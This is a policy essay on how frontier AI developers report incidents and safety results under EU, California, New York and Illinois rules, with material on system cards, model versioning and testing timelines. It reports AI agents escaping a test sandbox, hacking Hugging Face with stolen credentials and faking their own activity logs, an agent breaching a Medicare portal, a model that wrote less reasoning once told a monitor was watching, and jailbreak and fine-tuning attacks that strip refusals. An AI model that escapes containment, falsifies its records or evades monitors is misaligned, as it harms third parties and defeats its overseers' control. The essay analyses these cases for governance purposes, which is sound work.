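The EU Code requires seven items in the first report on an incident, including the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed, along with related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

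### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the answers to the test. The attack involved stolen credentials and more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

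Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. It found that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the breach.

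All the reporting deadlines depend on when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, and the investigation did not determine what the company knew and when. OpenAI must have known by July 21, so counting from that date gives the latest possible deadlines.

**The EU Code.** Breaking into another company's production systems with stolen credentials fits the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. OpenAI's first report to the AI Office was therefore due by July 26. The Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so it applies to models still in testing. The Act itself covers purely internal use only in some cases, and OpenAI might argue that a research model fell outside it.

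A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities but, according to KQED, did not name the AI Office. If OpenAI filed nothing in July, the office could not yet have demanded information, obtained access to models or ordered a recall. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists these as the office's enforcement powers. If OpenAI filed a first report on July 26 and the incident was still unresolved four weeks later, the next report would have been due by August 23, when those powers were in force.

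California's SB 53 had applied since January. If the breach qualified as a reportable incident, OpenAI had to report it by August 5 at the latest. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and no known damage came near $1 billion, so the law's first three categories of reportable incident do not apply. The remaining question is whether the breach counts as deception.

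The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena, who went through the definition in July, thought the element about evaluations was arguably met. They were less sure about deception, because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the last element, materially greater catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was limited and far short of mass casualties.

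The doubt about deception has weakened since then, because agents that fake their activity logs are hiding something. The case for the last element is also stronger than Snow's answer suggests. The statute's list of catastrophic events includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the breach was both on a small scale. But Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities make the potential consequences of its actions more serious, so a loose reading could make nearly any incident reportable. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, but Snow gave his answer before the investigators published their findings.

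**New York and Illinois.** Neither state's law was in force. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement. If the laws had been in force, the 72-hour deadline under either one would have passed by July 24. But both use California's definition, so OpenAI could have made the same argument for not reporting. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, since nothing suggests anyone's life was at risk.

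The public therefore learned of the breach from its victim and then from OpenAI's voluntary statement. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation, and California sued the company in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date" whether any company was complying with the law.

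### The Medicare breach

The Australian government waited longer to learn of a breach of its own systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was at least 63 days, counting from 30 June to 1 September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

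That gap is more than four times the longest deadline in the table. But the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so the gap alone does not prove that OpenAI would have missed one. A breach with minor effects would also fall outside the state definitions unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way they require. Under the EU Code, the duty to report would depend on whether the breach was "serious".

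Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia. The reporting rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require reports to public authorities in those jurisdictions. They do not require the developer to tell the victim, or a foreign government whose systems its model has entered. Chip Dispatch reports that Australia now plans its own AI safety regulator, with binding rules for frontier developers.

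### What a regulator can do before harm occurs

The Model Report gives the AI Office its best chance to act early. It arrives too late to stop a launch, but it contains enough for officials to challenge the developer's reasoning within days. Since August, they have also been able to demand more information or order a recall. The six-month outlook gives them some notice of the next model.

The internal-use summaries are the only regular private reports that states receive about danger before a model is released. New York's regulator may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois allows its officials to forward incident reports, including to the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. Only staff with a "specific need to know" may see the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing,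 because evidence about unreleased models is the most likely to matter for national security, which is mainly a federal concern.

Incident reports mostly come after the harm, so they can prevent only later incidents, though in principle that is still valuable. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and a regulator told of it then would have had more than a month before the breach became public to ask how secure the sandbox was. The regulator could also have warned other developers, who were running similar tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* dates the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta to only days after OpenAI's. But the state laws do not require developers to report near misses. The EU does somewhat better, since a near miss can oblige a developer to update its Model Report.

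Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an event to depend on how much the government would learn from it. Developers would report unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone had been harmed. They argue that the current definition is backwards, because often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, without the details in a report. This seems right, particularly for a report of four items, which takes a company very little work.

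New York may be able to move in this direction without a new statute. Its regulator can consider additional reporting requirements by rule, including on information gathered after an incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). This power is broad enough that it might also cover near misses, although a developer could challenge a rule that bypassed the statutory definition. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would let regulators scrutinize how companies develop their models (Fox-Sowell, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). OpenAI opposed California's earlier, stricter bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened.

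### Volume, secrecy and staff

A wider duty would bring more reports, and someone would have to define what it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Reporting also takes up the time of the engineers trying to contain the problem.

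Arnold and Llerena answer that the reporting burden can vary with the event. During an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice, then a full report once the problem is over. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report, and regulators with rule-making power could drop a type of event from the list once they understood it well. The EU Code already lets developers combine similar incidents in one report. These options don't settle the definition, but a wrong guess about whether to report has much smaller consequences when the report is a short notice rather than a long one.

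Companies also worry about trade secrets, and an account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. The states have largely accepted these concerns. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the versions shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The public will get only annual summaries of anonymized, combined details, which California will start producing in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Because so few companies are above the thresholds, a summary of a major breach may either identify the company or omit the details that made the breach worth studying.

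Arnold and Llerena accept the need for clear confidentiality rules, and would even let companies report some problems anonymously, so that companies do not suffer for looking for them. But they want governments to share the reports they receive. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so the AI Office could in principle share a report with the US or Australian government. They also favor publication where it is safe. In the days after the Hugging Face breach, outside researchers used public facts, which a confidential report would not have given them, to work out what remained unknown, such as how strong the sandbox was and how long OpenAI took to notice.

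The regulators are small. In September 2026, less than four months before the first 72-hour reports could arrive, New York announced the first full-time hire at its AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that federal testing before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to finish on time if a developer may launch once the government's deadline passes.

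New York and Illinois partly address the funding problem by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so a larger regulatory office need not compete with other public services for money. New York has also set up a research center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. Arnold and Llerena expect regulators to rely on outside auditors as well, and think such auditors could have done the detailed fact-finding that the breach required. To do that work, auditors would need the right to ask what the company knew and when, which METR and Redwood gave up as a condition of access.

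## What users and the public are told

Regulators receive most of their information in confidence. Everyone else depends on what the developer chooses or is required to publish. Researchers, journalists and voters want to know how dangerous a model is and whether the company kept its promises. A business that builds on the model, such as a firm selling software that summarizes medical records, needs to know when the model changes, because any change also affects its own product. The person typing a question mostly needs to know which model is answering.

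The rules in force in December 2026 do most for the public and least for the person typing.

| Audience | At release | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| The public | California: transparency report. EU Code: summary of the Model Report, where necessary | California: new report if the model is "substantially modified". EU Code: updated summary, where necessary |
| Businesses building on the model | EU: technical documentation, and answers to further questions within 14 days | EU: updated documentation, with no duty to announce it |
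| The person using it | Whatever is public, if they know the model's name | The same |

### California's transparency report

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) sets seven items for the transparency report that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish with a new or substantially modified model:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
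- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

None of these disclosures describes the model's dangers. The restrictions come closest, but they list what the developer forbids, and a reader cannot tell whether the model would refuse a forbidden request. Smaller developers are not required to disclose anything more.

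Large developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for this model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently write "none", whereas it would have to explain why under the EU Code. The last summary may be the most useful to outsiders, who can compare the report with the framework and look for promised steps that are missing.

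The law sets no length or level of detail for a summary, so one sentence reporting that the model stayed below every threshold might be enough. The law also does not require an exact version number, results with the safeguards removed or, for a modified model, a description of the changes. The main protection against an empty or slanted summary is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

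Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something has been removed, and investigators can later request the full text.

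The report can be part of a system card, the document that developers already publish with a model. The March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has several items that match California's list: OpenAI's website, a support channel, and links to the supported languages and usage policies.

### European summaries and the duty to businesses

Measure 10.2 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety framework and of each Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks, and the developer makes that judgment first. The summaries include high-level descriptions of the risk results and the safeguards, but signatories may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no publication date, and it exempts models that count as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed.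 The public therefore has a weaker claim to this information in the EU than in California, even though the European regulator receives far more.

European law entitles businesses to more information. *Article 53* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires a developer to keep information about its model up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input limits, license and training data. Safety test results are not on the list, so a business that wanted them would have to argue, perhaps correctly, that it can't understand the model's limitations without them.

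The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to updating their documentation when they update a model and keeping old versions for ten years after the model's launch. They must also publish contact details and answer a business's further questions within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The chapter encourages them to consider making the documentation public but doesn't require them to publish it.

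A duty to "make available" information is weaker than a duty to "notify", because the supplier only has to answer when asked. If a firm's medical summaries start leaving out drug doses, someone at the firm has to notice the omission before the firm can ask its supplier what happened, and it may then wait two weeks for the answer.

### Results with and without safeguards

An accurate summary of test results can still mislead, depending on whether the testers used the model with or without its safeguards. For example, a system card might report that a model gave no help with a chemical weapon. The model may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but refuse. If it is able, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) or theft of the weights could give someone that help. Testing the model without safeguards shows which case applies, but it cannot measure how well the safeguards prevent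 misuse through ordinary access.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish safety results from both before and after safeguards are added. The right response depends on how dangerous the model's capabilities are and how reliably it refuses harmful requests. A weak model that refuses reliably could probably be released, even with open weights. A weak model that refuses poorly may be safe for now, but its developer should improve the safeguards before building a stronger one. A dangerous model that refuses reliably might be acceptable behind a controlled interface if the company secures the weights. A dangerous model that complies with harmful requests should not be released at all.

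Bowen and colleagues tried this on four then-current models. Companies don't release versions without safeguards, so the researchers estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were bland enough that the released models almost never refused them. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. Another AI model graded the answers.

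| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same chemistry knowledge and differ only in the second column. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 could have been released through a controlled interface. If accuracy up to 80% is tolerable, all four models could have been released. The experiment used only 39 requests, too few to rank the three more cautious models, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is too wide to be due to chance. The paper presents the figures as an illustration, not as a judgment of the models.

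Its survey of company reports is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's card for o1 compared the model before and after safeguards in detail. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying its refusal rate, and gave no results for the model with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but not without them. Meta published its finding on weapons risk from Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, without specifying which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no results on dangerous capabilities, either with or without safeguards.

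One counterargument is that a safety case needs only one sound argument, so if the model can't help build a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses to. The paper's answer is that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. This is a fair point about planning, but it is a stronger reason to run the tests than to publish them. The tests also create a security risk, because a developer may have to make an unprotected version of the model for them, and somebody could steal it.

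By 2026, OpenAI's practice had moved toward the paper's proposal. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "helpful-only" version, trained to assist without refusing, for two of the biology results that it compares with the Critical threshold. On one of these tests, predicting how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. The card cautiously reports whichever result came closest to the threshold for these tests, but it doesn't show the ordinary model's score beside it.

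The card's jailbreak tests use another form of the model, which has had refusal training but runs without the separate filters OpenAI adds in production. OpenAI used the same setup for many of the tests in its GPT-5.5 cards and described it there as running "without system-level safeguards", which a hurried reader could take to mean no safeguards. There are three conditions to report: no protection, refusal training alone, and the full production system. The 2025 distinction between before and after obscures the second.

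SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that began on October 26, three weeks before launch. SecureBio received several variants of one checkpoint with different protections. On a benchmark of requests for help evading DNA suppliers' screening, the variants with production safeguards refused every request. With the biological filters switched off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, so the low refusal rate slightly overstates the problem. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

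A system card that gave only the production figure would have shown 100% both before and after the repair, even though anyone who got past the filters on the first variant would have met almost no resistance. SecureBio published its account on December 2, fifteen days after the model's public release.

### Models without a safety report

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family without a system card. A company spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", and OpenAI did not appear to plan a report (AllSides, 2025, citing TechCrunch). This reasoning has some force, since a weaker model may add little catastrophic risk if the company has already assessed a more capable one.

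But businesses needed the information whether or not GPT-4.1 could help anyone make a pathogen. Scores appeared later, when the model was added to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot in April would have wanted to know the lower score.

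In 2025, OpenAI decided for itself which of its models to call "frontier". Under SB 53, the company would now have to show that GPT-4.1 fell below the law's threshold for training compute, although the public could not easily check the figure.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and GPT-5.4 Pro without one. According to the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. The GPT-5 card had described that generation's Pro as the Thinking model run with more parallel computation. On this view, there was no second model to report on. That is reasonable if only the weights matter, but it is a poor way to judge risk. Several attempts at a hard problem can succeed where one fails,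 so a score for the ordinary setting may understate what a paying customer can do. The law does not clearly settle whether such a setting counts as a "substantially modified" model.

### One name, several models

Even a complete system card helps only readers who know which model they are using. A program that calls a hosted model names the model in each request, and developers offer two kinds of name. A fixed name, often ending in a date, refers to one saved version. A moving name refers to whichever version the developer currently considers best, so the same code can reach a different model next week. Customers who use a moving name don't have to switch versions manually. Fixed names are safer for anyone who has tested a product carefully, but developers eventually retire old versions, and the filters or hidden instructions around the model may still change under a fixed name. People using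 an app generally can't choose a fixed version.

Developers may also use a router, which is software that picks a model for each message. When GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT in August 2025, OpenAI announced as a feature a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The next month, after announcing the general plan, OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a stricter model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Users noticed the mid-conversation switches and complained. An OpenAI executive then explained that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but few people ask.

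Routing can also go wrong by accident. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer documents. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Users had complained of poor answers for weeks before the company found the cause, which it explained in a detailed post-mortem published that September.

GPT-6 Astra can treat users differently without switching them to another model. OpenAI trained it to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk, and it has separate rules for anyone it predicts is under 18. Approved security professionals can use GPT-6 Sol, a sibling model, with fewer refusals. The card discloses all this in general terms. A virologist whom the system flags by mistake could still have no idea why the model has become unhelpful, but notifying flagged users would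 also alert real attackers that they had been flagged.

OpenAI documents its updates, but in several forms. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) referred readers to two earlier cards for most of GPT-5.2's safeguards. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna first appeared in an appendix to the Astra card on September 22, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety document, followed fifteen days later and covered updated versions of both models, which kept their names. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was published on October 26 for another variant, GPT-6.1 Terra. This is a lot of disclosure by the standards of 2025, but readers can easily consult the wrong document, particularly when two versions share a name.

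The Astra card has a dated change log, in which OpenAI admits that a misconfigured test had produced wrong health scores. The card also compares Astra with older models, but OpenAI warns that those models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and may therefore differ from the published launch values. A reader who sees that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol can't be sure which version of Sol was tested.

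### Testing for a change from outside

Customers can sometimes catch an unannounced change themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical problem. A tester sends the same prompts many times to a hosted service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. Their measure is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

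where x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, and k scores how alike two pieces of text are. If the models are the same, answers resemble each other equally within and across the two sets, and the result is close to zero. A larger value than chance would produce indicates a difference.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, such as compressing the weights to save money. In a trial on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

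The method works best for open models, because anyone can run the reference copy. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Sol, a customer can only save answers today and compare them with next month's. A positive result doesn't identify the cause, since the provider may have changed the weights, the hidden instructions or a harmless setting. A change that affects only answers to questions about pathogens might not show up in ordinary text.

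Targeted questions can help with that, but smaller changes take more questions to detect. SecureBio's first variant went from refusing everything to refusing about 2%, so a single request would probably have exposed it. Most changes are smaller. On one set of cybersecurity conversations, OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.983 for safety and GPT-6 Sol at 0.957. If each conversation simply passes or fails, a tester would need roughly 670 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. A large business could run this test, but its account might be suspended for sending hundreds of suspicious requests.

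### A minimal change notice

It would be much cheaper for the developer to tell people. A usable notice could be short:

- the exact identifiers of the old and new versions
- the date of the change and the services it affects
- what changed: the weights, the hidden instructions, the filters or the routing
- effects that users are likely to notice, including more or fewer refusals
- whether the developer repeated its safety tests on the new version, with a link to the results
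- how long the old version will remain available

For the October update of GPT-6 Sol, this might have taken a hundred words and a link to the safety document that OpenAI published anyway. The fifth item matters most for safety because updates can unintentionally weaken safeguards, and a developer that skipped the tests would have to say so.

Notices could help attackers, which is partly why OpenAI keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal. For example, a notice that a new version refuses fewer requests about DNA screening could help someone misuse it. The developer should repair such a weakness before release, as OpenAI did, or else describe the change only as one to "biological safeguards" and send the details to a regulator. California's redaction rule already provides a precedent for this approach. However, a vague notice can also help a company hide an embarrassing result. Version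 identifiers, dates and confirmation that the model was retested give an attacker very little help, and they are most of what a business needs. Developers probably have to limit disclosure about the routing of flagged users to a published policy, with a way to appeal, since notifying each user would defeat the purpose of the routing.

The other worry is that nobody will read the notices. The Astra card alone gained six change-log entries in its first four weeks, and a company with a dozen models could easily send customers something every few days. People quickly learn to ignore such messages. Much of this information doesn't need a human reader, though. If every response carried the exact version identifier, a customer's software could detect a new version and automatically rerun the customer's own tests. Developers could put routine changes in a public log and save direct messages for safety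 results that got worse and changes to refusals or to what the model may do without permission. In a chat app, a small label naming the model that wrote each answer would be enough for most people.

The developer would at first decide which changes are routine, but version identifiers make that decision easier to challenge. If a customer's test results shift clearly while the identifier stays the same, the customer can ask the company about that specific discrepancy, and in Europe the company would normally have 14 days to answer.

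## How a model changes after its final evaluation

A version identifier shows customers that a model has changed, but not whether the old safety results still hold, which depends on what changed. Some changes alter the weights, so they can affect any answer the model gives. Others alter only the system prompt, the tools the model can use, the computing time it gets for each answer, or the filters that screen its output.

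### Changes to the weights

A developer may give testers one checkpoint and launch a later one, or put the tested model through another round of post-training to fix its formatting or make it friendlier. Each round can change more than the behavior the developer wanted to improve. For example, a model that learns to be more helpful may also refuse less, and one that learns to finish longer programming tasks may get better at breaking into computers.

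OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, is an early example. According to the *Scope of testing* section of its system card, OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint and then trained the model further to follow formats and instructions better. The company decided that its earlier results on frontier risks still applied because it considered the changes incremental and the base model the same. That may well have been right for o1, but better instruction following is not obviously harmless, since it could also make a model better at following the steps of an attack plan.

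An evaluator can allow for such changes in advance. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR asked whether the new model was a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5. METR had already judged that further development of the same kind was very unlikely to let AI automate AI research, or copy itself and survive outside human control, without a dramatic break in the trend. A later checkpoint does not automatically invalidate such an assessment, because it already covers versions that do not exist yet. But the method works only when a model's capabilities are well below the dangerous level, and in cybersecurity GPT-6 Astra has already reached that level.

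When a developer does repeat its tests, some results may improve while others get worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it gives undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Anthropic presents 5.1 as a new model, so this was a larger change than a routine update. Still, a company that had repeated only the test for false completion claims would have seen the improvement and missed both declines.

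Customers can change the weights too. Several developers sell fine-tuning, in which a business uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The developer's final evaluation does not cover that copy. Bowen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can restore the unsafe behavior that safeguards suppressed. Developers usually screen the uploaded examples, but attackers can easily get past the screening, and in early 2025 Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the data. In 2023, Zhan, Fang and colleagues needed as few as 340 examples to remove GPT-4's refusal training, and their attack succeeded 95% of the time.

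Fine-tuning can also change behavior that nobody was trying to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. A customer who checked only the tuned model's code would have missed the misaligned answers.

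Compression changes the weights as well. Storing each parameter with fewer digits lets a company run the model on cheaper hardware, and most answers hardly change. The rounding matters when two responses were almost equally likely. If the model was only slightly more likely to refuse a request than to answer it, a small rounding error can turn the refusal into an answer, and an average benchmark score may not show the change. Gao and colleagues detected 11 hosted Llama services that differed from the published weights, but this does not show that those services were less safe.

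### Changes around the weights

When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. A business that uses the API writes its own system prompt, so it may not get that improvement.

Adding even one sentence to a prompt can invalidate an evaluation result. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a decoy storage system while a monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less of it, in some attacks none, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught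 them all. An operator who mentions monitoring in a system prompt, perhaps as a deterrent, could therefore weaken a safeguard that caught every successful attack in testing.

New tools change what a model can do. With a command line, for example, a model can carry out a network attack that it could otherwise only describe. Results also depend on the harness, the software that presents a task to the model and passes on its actions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the organization that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, measured Astra at 63% with one harness and 99% with another. OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only one score, 99.9%. The puzzles have nothing to do with weapons, but if a developer set a danger threshold of 80% on a test that behaved the same way, the choice of harness would determine whether the model crossed it.

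More computing time per answer can have a similar effect, though not for every model. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, the Claude Fable 5 family scored about 11.5% at its lowest effort setting and 30.9% at its highest. GPT-5.5 stayed at 5–6% at every setting. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, took these figures from Anthropic's system card. No single multiplier fits both results, so a developer has to measure the effect for each model.

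Extra thinking can also make a model easier to supervise. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a covert task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with thinking switched off and 13.9% with it on. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra also evaded monitors of its reasoning more easily at low effort. A developer that tested only at maximum effort might see the model at its most capable but miss the setting at which it is hardest to monitor.

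According to an unofficial summary by 4o4 AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that runs more computation in parallel, separately only "in certain cases" where the parallel computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. GPT-5.5's coding scores stayed flat when it thought for longer, which gives that policy some support, although thinking for longer is different from making several attempts at once.

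Finally, a developer can change the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable's filters block some biology and cybersecurity work that Mythos will do for approved users. An outside test of a filtered model partly measures its filters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks partway through and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic loosened the filters, the score could change even though the weights had not.

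Developers often adjust filters, partly because customers complain when harmless work gets blocked. Anthropic changed Fable 5.1's cyber filters to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and it now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Two days after Fable 5's release, the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model already referred to the "initial version" of its safeguards on frontier AI development, so Anthropic had apparently replaced that version by then.

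### Why testers often see a different version

Developers could avoid many of these problems by finishing a model, freezing everything and then testing it. They rarely do this, because a finished model earns no revenue until it is released. Testing much earlier does not solve the problem, because testers then examine a different model from the final one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that benchmark results may be uninformative before a model has been fine-tuned. But testers who wait for the final model have little time.

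Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, shows that outside testers often get much less time. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table gives the main cases from 2025 and 2026, along with METR's test of Mythos 5.1, which comes from Anthropic's card. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart.

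| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Access or testing time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | About 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks, including three weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days, with an early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
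| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Only GPT-5 reaches the Code's figure, and just barely, since four weeks contain 20 business days. METR spent about 15 of those days on the evaluation. In 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview, so there is no clear trend toward longer access. The list covers only cases with a published duration, and miclchen cautions that it may not represent the industry. It also leaves out the company's own testing, which may take much longer.

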